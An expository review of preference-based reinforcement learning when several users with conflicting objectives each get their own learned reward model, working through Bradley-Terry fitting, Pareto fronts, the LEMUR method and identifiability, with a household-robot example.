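# Learning a separate reward model for each user when users' objectives conflict

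## Background: rewards, comparisons and multiple objectives

Suppose a household robot fetches things for two people who share a flat. One wants things quickly, while the other sleeps during the day and wants the robot to be quiet. Walking faster makes more noise, so no single way of walking is best for both. If the robot's makers train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a numerical reward, they have to decide whose preferences the reward should reflect. One option is to learn a separate reward for each person from that person's judgements, and to treat serving each person as a separate objective.

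Engineers already build robots that have to handle this tension. *Minimizing Acoustic Noise* (2025) describes a four-legged indoor robot with a "quiet factor" that runs from 0, which prioritises speed, to 1, which prioritises silence. *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (2025) used the speed at which the feet hit the floor as a proxy for footstep noise, and found that quieter walking was somewhat less robust. In both cases the engineers chose what to measure. This works if they measured the right thing and somebody has the authority to choose the setting. But the sleeper may mind sudden clatter more than average loudness, and the two flatmates would move the setting in opposite directions. Research on personal robots has mostly ignored such disagreements. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) note that most earlier work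 adapts to a single user. They study an assistive robot that faces conflicting preferences from a caregiver and the person in care.

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent (here, the robot's control program) is in a state $s$, a description of its situation such as position, speed and time of day. It takes an action $a$, such as a set of motor commands, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to the step. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is the thing that training changes. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less:

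$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) apply the same terms to chatbots, treating the prompt as the state and the response as the action. They note that many methods ignore the sequence of steps and handle each prompt on its own.

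### Learning a reward from comparisons

All of this takes $r$ as given, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. In practice engineers guess, using a routine described in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021). They assign rewards and penalties to events, train the agent, watch what it does, adjust the numbers, and repeat until the behaviour is acceptable.

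Preference-based reinforcement learning relies on the fact that people who cannot write a reward function may still recognise good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues built a version that runs three processes at the same time. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the current estimate of the reward. The system picks pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks which is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The system also trains a neural network on all the answers so far to estimate the reward. They asked for comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

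On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to nearly match one trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed even with 5,500 human comparisons, and on one game the agent never got past the first level. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves made in under an hour. The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them all at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

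To turn comparisons into a reward, the method assumes that the user has a latent utility, an unobserved score for behaviour which the choices reflect. The learned function that stands in for it, $\hat r$, is the reward model. Write $\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the total that the reward model gives to a clip $\sigma$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and first served to rank competitors, ties these totals to the user's choices:

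$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)]\big)}.$$

Here $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the user prefers the first clip. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. If the difference is 0, the model predicts an even split. If it is 1, the model predicts that the user picks the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time, and if it is 3, 95% of the time. Chess ratings work much like this, since a gap in rating points corresponds to a chance of winning.

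Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ to make the user's actual answers as probable as possible. For a dataset $D$ of comparisons, with $y=1$ if the user chose the first clip, 0 for the second and ½ for a tie, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\in D} \Big[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \Big].$$

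If the reward model gave a 95% probability to the clip the user chose, that comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss. If it gave 5%, the comparison adds about 3. Training raises the scores of chosen clips and lowers those of rejected ones, with the largest corrections where the model was confidently wrong. The user never scores individual steps, but the model still learns a reward for each step because one function has to account for all the clips at once. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two clips' features.

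The loss depends only on differences in reward, so it doesn't determine where zero lies. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any prediction if the clips are of equal length. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to a standard mean and spread. This is harmless for one user, but less obviously so when adding one user's rewards to another's.

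The formula also rests on assumptions about why answers vary. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions that leads to it. Each option has a fixed true utility, each person perceives that utility with a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two options follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, people disagree because they perceive the same true utilities with different biases. Sun and colleagues add that the formula also follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random, which is the natural interpretation for a single user who sometimes wavers.

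Each flatmate alone fits the single-user reading, but together they do not fit the shared-scale reading. Suppose that each always answers according to their own preference and that both answer equally often about a fast, noisy clip and a slow, quiet one. Their answers split evenly, so a pooled reward model, fitted to everyone's comparisons together, gives both clips the same score. That score matches neither person's preference. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) uses the image of lukewarm coffee for everyone for this result. The problem may have been present from the start. Christiano and colleagues found that human comparisons often did slightly worse than synthetic ones on Atari, and they listed inconsistency between contractors who judged the same run as one possible reason.

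### Several objectives at once

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps conflicting goals apart. The reward becomes a vector $\mathbf r(s,a) = (r_1,\dots,r_m)$ with one entry per objective, and so does the expected return of a policy:

$$\mathbf V^\pi = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Two numbers always have an order, but two vectors may not. Some invented returns for the household robot show what follows:

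| Gait | Return for speed | Return for quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Dash | 10 | 2 |
| Trot | 7 | 6 |
| Creep | 3 | 9 |
| Shuffle | 5 | 5 |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Trot dominates Shuffle, so nobody has a reason to choose Shuffle over Trot. None of Dash, Trot and Creep dominates another. These three form the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy can beat on one objective without doing worse on another.

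The most common way to pick one of them is to use a weighted sum. The designer chooses non-negative weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ that add up to 1 and maximises $\mathbf w^\top \mathbf V^\pi$. In the table, Dash has the highest weighted sum when the weight on speed is above 4/7 (about 0.57), Creep when it is below 3/7 (about 0.43), and Trot in between. Raising the weight on speed from 0.56 to 0.58 therefore switches the robot from Trot to Dash and cuts its return for quiet from 6 to 2. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) cites such jumps as one reason to distrust reward design by trial and error. In this example, each gait on the front is selected by some weighting, but that does not always hold. The part of the front that weighted sums can reach is called the convex coverage set.

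Hayes and colleagues give two reasons not to fix the weights in advance and combine the objectives into a single reward. The first is that doing so can miss better policies. In one example, a wet clutch had to engage both fast and smoothly. An initial study combined the two aims into one reward and got acceptable results, but a later study tried several ways of weighing them and found better policies. They also argue that engineers can't see the reasons for a decision from a single number. If a robot smashes a vase, its engineer may learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate returns, the engineer could see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the dog by 0.5%, and could then debate whether that was a good trade.

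Nearly all of this work assumes that the designer already has a correct reward function for each objective and that only the trade-off between objectives is undecided. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) is a typical example. Its objectives are safety, time and energy, and training yields policies for different weightings of them. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) also predicts the weights that suit a particular user of a navigation robot, but the designer still supplies the rewards being weighted. In this literature, for example in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user's "preference" is a vector of weights, whereas in preference-based reinforcement learning it is a judgement between two clips.

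### When the objectives are people

*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) already treated the people an agent serves as its objectives. It defined a policy as Pareto-optimal if every other policy that gives one user a higher expected utility gives another a lower one. That definition takes the users' utility functions as given, but the flatmates cannot supply theirs, for the same reason that nobody can write the reward for scrambling an egg.

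Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, classify the field by whether an agent receives rewards or human judgements and whether it has one objective or several. Of the four combinations, human judgements with several objectives is the least developed. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask people to compare clips under stated weights, such as 70% for speed and 30% for quiet. Drago and colleagues object that this is a lot to ask, since the person has to put numbers on both qualities and combine them. In their own method, a single person says when two clips are incomparable because each is better in some respect. They see a close parallel with groups of people, in which objectives correspond to individuals and dominance corresponds to unanimity.

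Asking each person only for their own view avoids the arithmetic. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, set the problem up this way. User $j$ has a latent utility $u_j(s,a)$ which the agent never observes. The agent learns an estimate $\hat r_j$ from that user's comparisons and stacks the estimates into a reward vector

$$\hat{\mathbf r}(s,a) = \big(\hat r_1(s,a),\dots,\hat r_m(s,a)\big),$$

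where $m$ is now the number of users. It need not equal the number of physical quantities at stake. In one of their illustrations the environment has rewards for forward velocity, jump height and energy cost, and two users weigh these differently, so the learned vector has two entries. The weights that a policy places on those entries, its policy weights, trade one person off against another.

The question is then whether an agent can recover several people's utilities from their comparisons alone, accurately enough that the trade-offs it computes match the real trade-offs between those people. An error in one user's reward model harms that user and also changes what everyone else appears to be giving up.

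How much this matters depends on what the agent is supposed to produce, and researchers have different aims. One aim is a single policy for all users. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a Markov decision process with one reward function per user and, in one of its two frameworks, combines the learned rewards into a single model. Combining rewards requires a welfare rule, a formula such as the mean or the minimum that turns several people's values into one number. A shared policy is hard to avoid when the same behaviour affects several users, as when both flatmates are at home with one robot.

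Park and colleagues' other framework gives each user their own policy. Where this is possible, it does at least as well on average as a single shared policy, provided the system knows the users' preferences accurately. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) proves this for a choice between two behaviours. Let $z_u$ be the probability that user $u$ prefers the first. One choice for everybody achieves $\max(\mathbb E[z_u],\,1-\mathbb E[z_u])$, while separate choices achieve $\mathbb E[\max(z_u,\,1-z_u)]$, which is never smaller. With two users at 0.9 and 0.2, the values are 0.55 and 0.85. With users at 0.9 and 0.7, both values are 0.8, so personalising gains nothing. Personalising helps only if users disagree about which behaviour is better, not if they merely differ in how strongly they favour the same one. A chatbot can easily personalise its behaviour, since each user sees only their own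 conversation.

The remaining aim is to produce a set of policies to choose from. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) seeks a set that contains the best policy for each distinct group of people. Adikari and colleagues also want the set to include compromises, and train a population of policies with different policy weights. Hayes and colleagues recommend computing a set of good policies when the trade-off is hard to state beforehand. For example, if farmers, shoreline residents and a power company want different water levels in a reservoir, a council can choose after seeing the options. Adikari and colleagues instead let each user pick the policy that suits them best. This works if the robot serves the flatmates at different hours, but if it has to serve both at once, they still need a way to agree on a policy.

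## How a separate reward model is learned for each user

LEMUR, the method that Adikari and colleagues built for this setting, fits one reward model to each user's comparisons and then trains a group of policies on all the models at once. Most of its parts come from earlier work. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, developed the early exploration and the handling of stored experience for agents that learn from one user. The optimiser comes from Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, and the form of the reward model from Mu and colleagues. Adikari and colleagues' own contribution is to keep the users separate throughout, from asking them questions to training the policies.

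### Users and reward components

Suppose the environment has $d$ reward components, $\mathbf r(s,a) = (r_1,\dots,r_d)$, such as speed and quiet. The agent never observes them. Each of the $m$ users has a profile $\boldsymbol\omega_j$, a list of $d$ non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the user's latent utility is the weighted sum

$$u_j(s,a) = \boldsymbol\omega_j^\top \mathbf r(s,a).$$

The learned reward vector still has one entry per user, so its length is the number of users, $m$, and not the number of reward components, $d$. The two are easy to confuse because many experiments set both to 2, but they differ in the lunar lander simulation that Adikari and colleagues use, where a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. The reward there has four components: progress towards the pad, fuel for the main engine, fuel for the side engines, and the outcome of the landing. One user has the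 profile (0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05) and the other (0.6, 0.05, 0.3, 0.05), so they disagree about which engine's fuel to save. The learned vector has two entries, each of which combines all four components according to one user's profile. If there were twenty users who cared only about speed and quiet, the learned vector would have twenty entries, each combining two components.

This choice limits which trade-offs the agent considers. If the reward models were perfect, putting policy weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ on the users would be the same as putting the weights $\sum_j w_j \boldsymbol\omega_j$ on the components. Suppose the flatmate in a hurry has the profile (0.8, 0.2) on speed and quiet, and the sleeper has (0.2, 0.8). Then every policy the robot trains gives speed a weight between 0.2 and 0.8. The robot never trains a gait for somebody who cares only about speed, which is sensible if it serves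 only the two flatmates, but a guest with more extreme tastes may find that none of the policies suits them.

A method can learn a separate reward model for each judge even when the judges don't conflict. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) also fit a model to each expert's comparisons, but each expert judges a different agent in a team, and they merge the models into one reward for the whole team. In LEMUR, the users judge the same agent, and their models stay separate.

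### One pair of clips, two users

Take two clips of the household robot. The first scores 3 for speed and 1 for quiet, and the second scores 1 for speed and 3 for quiet. For the flatmate in a hurry, the first clip is worth $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.6$ and the second $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$, a gap of +1.2. The sleeper's figures are the reverse, a gap of −1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model the first flatmate prefers the first clip with probability

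$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.2}} \approx 0.77,$$

and the sleeper does so with probability 0.23.

If both flatmates judge the pair equally often, their combined answers are again evenly split, and a pooled model learns a gap of 0, however many answers come in. Two separate reward models, each fitted to one flatmate's answers, recover gaps of +1.2 and −1.2. The pooled model's average cross-entropy loss is 0.69 per comparison, the same as for a coin toss, while the separate models' is 0.54. The remaining loss comes from inconsistency in each flatmate's own answers, which no model can remove.

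The pooled model still learns whatever the two flatmates agree on, for instance that a clip scoring (3, 3) beats one scoring (1, 1). It can even find a compromise. The table below shows what each gait from the earlier example is worth to each flatmate.

| Gait | Speed, quiet | Flatmate in a hurry | Sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash | 10, 2 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Trot | 7, 6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Creep | 3, 9 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

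If the flatmates compared whole runs, the hurried one would prefer Trot to Dash 17% of the time and the sleeper 93% of the time. The average is 55%, so a pooled model would rank Trot slightly above Dash and, by symmetry, slightly above Creep. It would therefore recommend Trot, which does have the highest average utility. But it would estimate Trot's lead at 0.2, when the average of the two flatmates' true gaps is 0.5. It also couldn't offer Dash to one flatmate and Creep to the other, or show that moving from Dash to Trot lowers the hurried flatmate's utility by 1.6 and raises the sleeper's by 2.6.

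The separate models recover the gap of 1.2 only because these imaginary flatmates choose each clip with exactly the probability the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. If a user always picked the first clip, the fitted gap could keep growing past 1.2, since a larger gap always makes those answers more probable. The scripted users in LEMUR's main experiments are this consistent, because they compute both scores and always choose the higher. Their answers determine which clip is better, but the size of the learned gap depends on how long training runs and on what the other comparisons allow. That size matters once the agent adds one user's learned rewards to another's.

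### Exploring before anyone gives feedback

At the start of training a robot moves more or less at random. Two clips of it twitching on the floor give a user little to choose between, and answers about them carry little information. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by letting the agent explore for a while before it asks anything. During this phase it earns a made-up reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

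$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th closest to $s_t$ among the states it has already stored. A state in a crowded region earns little and an isolated one earns a lot, so the agent spreads out over the states it can reach.

LEMUR does the same for 50,000 to 100,000 steps, depending on the environment, and stores everything in a buffer. With several users, exploration has to produce behaviours that each of them can tell apart, but the formula takes no account of what any of them cares about. In three of LEMUR's four environments, one component is the effort the agent puts into its movements. This depends on the action, while the exploration reward measures only distance between states. An agent that visits a wide range of states will probably vary its effort too, but the formula doesn't require it to. A sleeper who minds sudden clatter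 is in a worse position if clattering and silent footsteps look almost identical in the robot's record of its state, because exploration and the reward model then have little information for telling them apart, however many questions the sleeper answers.

### Questioning each user and fitting their model

The system collects feedback in a session after exploration and in further sessions at intervals throughout training. In each session, it goes through the users one at a time and shows each user randomly drawn pairs of 50-step clips. The user picks the better clip in each pair, and the system adds the answers to a separate dataset for that user. Each user answers between 200 and 500 questions per session. The algorithm draws different random pairs for each user, since the method doesn't require two users to judge the same clips.

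Each user also has their own neural network, which takes a state and an action as input and has three hidden layers of 256 units. The system fits the network to that user's answers by minimising the cross-entropy loss, with 100 passes through the data after the first session and 30 after each later one. The networks share no parameters, so the sleeper's answers cannot alter the model for the flatmate who is in a hurry.

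The drawback is that each user has to teach the agent everything from scratch, even preferences the users share. Both lunar lander users put a weight of 0.6 on progress towards the pad, but each network has to learn this from its own user's answers. Similarly, neither flatmate wants the robot to fall over, but each has to teach it this separately.

One weakness of LEMUR is that it draws the pairs for every session from the buffer that the agent filled during exploration. Adikari and colleagues question users throughout training because a fixed reward model, like the one behind the endless Pong rallies, becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the behaviour the model was fitted to. Asking new questions about behaviour from exploration addresses only part of that problem. If the trained policies run faster than anything in the buffer, no user has judged running that fast, and the reward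 models have to extrapolate. Mu and colleagues instead draw pairs from the experience that the policy gathers as it trains, and favour behaviour close to what it currently does. LEMUR could presumably do the same.

### Relabelling stored experience

The policies learn through soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate future return and another to choose actions, with a bonus for varied behaviour. It is off-policy, meaning it can learn from steps taken by earlier or different policies. The agent stores each step in a replay buffer and reuses it many times, so the robot needs to run much less.

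Stored rewards become outdated while the reward model is still being learned. Suppose the agent stores a heavy footstep when the sleeper's model scores it at −0.1. After another session, the model scores the same footstep at −0.9. If the buffer still holds −0.1, the policy keeps learning that heavy footsteps are nearly harmless. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience. These algorithms cope better with a changing reward but need far more experience.

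Lee and colleagues' remedy is to recompute every reward stored in the buffer whenever the reward model changes. In their tests, this substantially improved learning on a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to walk. On three simulated movement tasks, their agent needed no more than 1,400 comparisons to match one trained on the true reward. Their version of the earlier on-policy method did not match its own true-reward counterpart even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

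LEMUR stores each step with a vector of learned rewards, one per user. After a session, it recomputes all of these rewards, which takes computing time but no further effort from the users.

### Training a population of policies

The learned reward $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is a vector with one entry per user, so the agent cannot maximise it directly as it could a single reward. LEMUR instead uses an approach that Felten and colleagues call decomposition, which chooses several sets of weights and treats each set as an ordinary problem with a single reward. Policy $i$ gets policy weights $\mathbf w_i$ over the users and learns to maximise the return from $\mathbf w_i^\top \hat{\mathbf r}$. LEMUR trains six such policies and begins with evenly spaced weights.

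For two users, this gives the first user weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Applied to the three gaits in the table, the first two weights select Dash, the middle two select Trot and the last two select Creep, so six policies yield only three distinct behaviours. At 0.6, for example, Trot scores $0.6 \times 6.8 + 0.4 \times 6.2 = 6.56$, just ahead of Dash at 6.48. A real robot has a continuous range of gaits, so the six policies would usually differ more, but avoiding duplicates is one reason to adjust the weights during training. The optimiser shifts each $\mathbf w_i$ according to where the current policies lie, so that they spread out along the front. Felten and colleagues write that each policy in such a set should be close to the best possible for its trade-off, and that the policies together should offer a wide range of compromises.

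LEMUR's policies share one replay buffer. Six separate training runs would also work, but they would need six times as much experience. The buffer stores all the users' rewards for each step, so a policy that favours quiet can learn from a step taken by one that favours speed, using its own weighted sum of the rewards. LEMUR also transfers network parameters between policies with neighbouring weights, on the assumption that similar trade-offs have similar solutions.

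The cycle then repeats. The policies gather more experience, and the system questions the users again, updates their reward models, and relabels the buffer. The final output is the whole set of policies.

### Three kinds of weight

Up to this point each reward model could be a network that outputs a single number. The version of LEMUR in the main experiments is more elaborate, and it brings in another kind of weight:

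| Weight | Entries | What it combines | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| User profile $\boldsymbol\omega_j$ | $d$ | Components, into user $j$'s utility | Fixed; the researchers set it for scripted users |
| Query weight $\boldsymbol\omega^{(n)}$ | $d$ | Components, for one question only | A random draw near the user's profile |
| Policy weight $\mathbf w_i$ | $m$ | Users' learned rewards, for one policy | The optimiser |

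The first two belong to reward learning and the third to policy training. No comparison ever changes a policy weight.

In this version user $j$'s network outputs $d$ numbers, $\hat{\mathbf R}_j(s,a)$, as its guess at the hidden components. Every question comes with a query weight $\boldsymbol\omega$, and the user is supposed to answer as someone with that trade-off would. The Bradley-Terry model then applies to the weighted sums:

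$$P_j(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \mid \boldsymbol\omega) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \boldsymbol\omega^\top \hat{\mathbf R}_j(s_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \boldsymbol\omega^\top \hat{\mathbf R}_j(s_t^1,a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \boldsymbol\omega^\top \hat{\mathbf R}_j(s_t^2,a_t^2)}.$$

The query weight is used only when adding up the network's outputs, not as an input to the network. For policy training, the system uses the user's own profile instead, taking $\hat r_j = \boldsymbol\omega_j^\top \hat{\mathbf R}_j$ as that user's learned reward.

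Varying the weight helps because each answer gives information about only one combination of the components. Suppose the network has two candidate scores for a clip on speed and quiet, (3, 1) and (2, 5). Under the profile (0.8, 0.2) both come to 2.6, so no question asked at that profile can distinguish them. Under (0.7, 0.3) they come to 2.4 and 2.9, so an answer can provide evidence for one over the other.

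LEMUR draws the query weights from a Dirichlet distribution, $\boldsymbol\omega^{(n)} \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\kappa\,\boldsymbol\omega_j)$, which produces random lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The average of the draws is the user's profile, and $\kappa$ controls how tightly they cluster around it. Adikari and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 30. For a user with the profile (0.6, 0.4), the first weight then has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it lies between 0.51 and 0.69 in roughly two thirds of the questions. In about one in eight questions it is below 0.5, and the user has to answer as somebody with the opposite leaning. As $\kappa$ grows, the draws get closer to the profile and the method becomes ordinary fitting of $u_j$.

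Mu and colleagues, who introduced questions of this kind, ask about a much wider range of weights than LEMUR does. They assume one user who can judge any pair under any weights. In each session they ask about 300 pairs under ten weights each, for a total of 3,000 answers. LEMUR can keep its questions close to the profile because it uses only the components at the profile, so the learned reward is unaffected even if the components far from it are wrong.

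### What the learner has to know about the user

When questions are asked under stated weights, the learner needs the trade-off behind every answer and each user's profile, which it uses both to draw the query weights and to compute $\hat r_j$ at the end. An agent in a real flat would have neither. Scripted users avoid this problem because the researchers wrote their profiles. For the sleeper, someone would have to decide that the relevant components are speed and quiet, find out that the sleeper weighs them at 0.2 and 0.8, and then persuade the sleeper to answer some questions as if the weights were 0.3 and 0.7. Asking people only for their own view was meant to avoid this arithmetic.

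Adikari and colleagues reply that the assumption is standard in preference-based multi-objective work. They also call it weaker than the assumption behind any experiment with scripted users, that the simulated user's utility is a known function of the true reward. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't show how to get the weights from a person. They suggest that a profile obtained from a real user would be approximate, and that $\kappa$ can express how much to trust it. This seems reasonable, but the method still needs a profile to start from.

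The paper also gives two conflicting descriptions of how the scripted users answered. In the labelling formula, each user answers under the weight drawn for that question, but according to a passage about the comparison methods, users answer every question under their own fixed weights, "exactly as in LEMUR". If the second description were true, the learner would fit some answers under weights that did not produce them. The formula is probably right, because it is explicit and agrees with the algorithm.

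In a simpler variant of LEMUR, each user has an ensemble of three networks that each output a single number, and the system fits them to that user's comparisons in the ordinary way. Lee and colleagues used the same arrangement for their one user. The learner never uses a profile, doesn't need to know $d$, and doesn't assume that the user's utility is a weighted sum. It can model a sleeper who is indifferent to noise below some level and furious above it as well as it can model any other user. In simulation, this variant still learned useful compromises, although the weight-conditioned version did somewhat better and varied less between runs. Adikari and colleagues suggest that this is because the varied questions keep the network from overfitting, but say they have not established this. For an agent that serves real people, the simpler variant looks like the better starting point.

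### What changes compared with a single reward

Conflict between users changes surprisingly little about how each reward model is learned. Drago and colleagues list four properties that a learner loses when it moves from one reward to a vector of rewards: a complete ranking of behaviour, a convex loss function (one with no false minima), a reward that is determined up to a constant, and a single best policy. They consider one person who may call two clips of behaviour incomparable. When each answer comes from a known user who states a plain preference, the first two properties still hold. Each user's answers rank any two clips, and the loss for each model remains convex in the difference between the clips' scores. Drago and colleagues accordingly describe learning from separate feedback on each objective as a reduction to single-objective problems.

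As the gaits show, no single policy is best for both users, and changing rewards have an effect that they don't have with one user. Doubling all the scores from one person's reward model doesn't change the best policy for that person. But if the sleeper's scores double after a feedback session while the other flatmate's stay the same, the best policy under weights (0.4, 0.6) switches from Trot to Creep, even though neither flatmate has changed their mind.

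Collecting feedback is the largest practical burden, because each new user must answer a full set of questions. The extra network each user needs is a small addition by comparison. On LEMUR's running task, the default is 3,900 comparisons per user, so two users answer 7,800 in total and four answer 15,600. In the method's small trial with people, each person answered 200 comparisons in a little under half an hour. At that pace, 3,900 would take each person almost ten hours. Adikari and colleagues got adequate policies from as few as 260 comparisons per scripted user, so far fewer than the default can be enough.

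If the total number of questions is fixed, adding users makes each model less accurate. When $n$ answers from one user favour the first clip with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. In the worked example, with 200 answers split between two users, the error on each gap of 1.2 is about 0.24. With the same 200 split between twenty users, the error is 0.75, large enough that the agent will sometimes get a user's preference backwards. A network does better than this in practice because it learns from many different clips at once, but with twenty users each model still has only a twentieth of the answers.

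## Theory: what comparisons can and cannot tell about users' rewards

More comparisons make each user's reward model more accurate, but they cannot determine its zero point or scale, because the Bradley-Terry formula makes the same predictions for many different rewards. This ambiguity rarely matters when an agent serves one person, but it can change which policy ranks as the best compromise when the agent adds or multiplies several people's rewards.

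### Zero and scale in the Bradley-Terry formula

The formula in the earlier sections left out how consistently a user answers. With that included, it is

$$P_j(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta_j\,[U_j(\sigma^1)-U_j(\sigma^2)]\big)},$$

where $U_j(\sigma)$ is the total latent utility of clip $\sigma$ to user $j$, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely the user's answers follow it. At $\beta_j = 0$ the user answers at random. As $\beta_j$ grows, the user almost always picks the better clip.

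As before, a constant added to every clip's utility cancels. Tripling every utility and dividing $\beta_j$ by three also leaves the probabilities of the user's answers unchanged. The answers therefore determine only the product of the user's consistency and the gap in utility. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) illustrates the size of the effect. If a user who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time becomes twice as noisy, their accuracy falls to 75%. Halving the utility gap would have the same effect, so someone who sees only the 75% cannot tell which change occurred.

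Researchers call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well even with unlimited answers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified these reward functions for several kinds of feedback. They assume $\beta$ is known, which fixes the reward's scale. Comparisons of whole runs don't determine the reward's zero point, or whether it includes bonuses for reaching a state that are subtracted when the agent leaves. If users can compare fragments of any length, including empty ones, their answers also fix the zero, since comparing one step with no step shows whether that step is worth more than nothing. LEMUR's clips are all the same length, so its comparisons don't determine the zero. In principle a designer could ask the sleeper to choose between two seconds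 of a walking robot and nothing, but it is unclear what the sleeper would be picturing.

Noisy answers can tell us more about a user's rewards than noiseless ones. If $\beta$ is known and a flatmate picks one clip over another 77% of the time, we can work out the size of the gap between their rewards. If the flatmate picks it every time, we learn only that its reward is higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons are consistent with more reward functions than noisy ones are, though they stress that this relies on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on asking about each pair many times. Real datasets seldom repeat pairs that often. Sun and colleagues point out that in language-model training a response usually appears in just one comparison, so we can't measure how often users prefer it to another. The reward model has to infer the size of the gap from answers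 about similar items.

For a single user, a correct ranking of the options is often enough. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used only to pick the best of several finished responses just has to rank them correctly. A ranking is not enough for a robot that faces chance outcomes, because choosing between a certain Trot and a gamble on Dash or Creep depends on how far apart the user's rewards for the three are.

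### Adding one user's rewards to another's

Suppose user A's fitted reward gap between two policies is +3, so A prefers the first 95% of the time, and user B's is −1, so B prefers the second 73% of the time. The gaps sum to +2, which favours the first policy. But the comparisons would look the same whether A cares three times as much as B or only answers three times as consistently. If A is only more consistent, the true gaps are +1 and −1, and the policies should tie.

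Multiplying one user's returns by a positive number does not change which policies are on the Pareto front, but it does change what the policy weights mean. If A's rewards are inflated threefold, equal policy weights are equivalent to weights of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B.

If the hurried flatmate answers three times as consistently as the sleeper, equal weights on the fitted rewards select Dash instead of Trot. LEMUR's six starting weights then give four policies to Dash and one to each of the other gaits, instead of two to each. All three gaits are still available, so flatmates who each pick their own policy lose little. But a designer who deploys the equal-weight policy as the neutral choice unknowingly favours the hurried flatmate.

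Some methods avoid the problem by giving everyone the same $\beta$. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) estimates average utility across users and assumes nothing about how one person's utilities relate to another's. But the average has a definite value only because the model applies the same Bradley-Terry formula, with the same noise, to every user.

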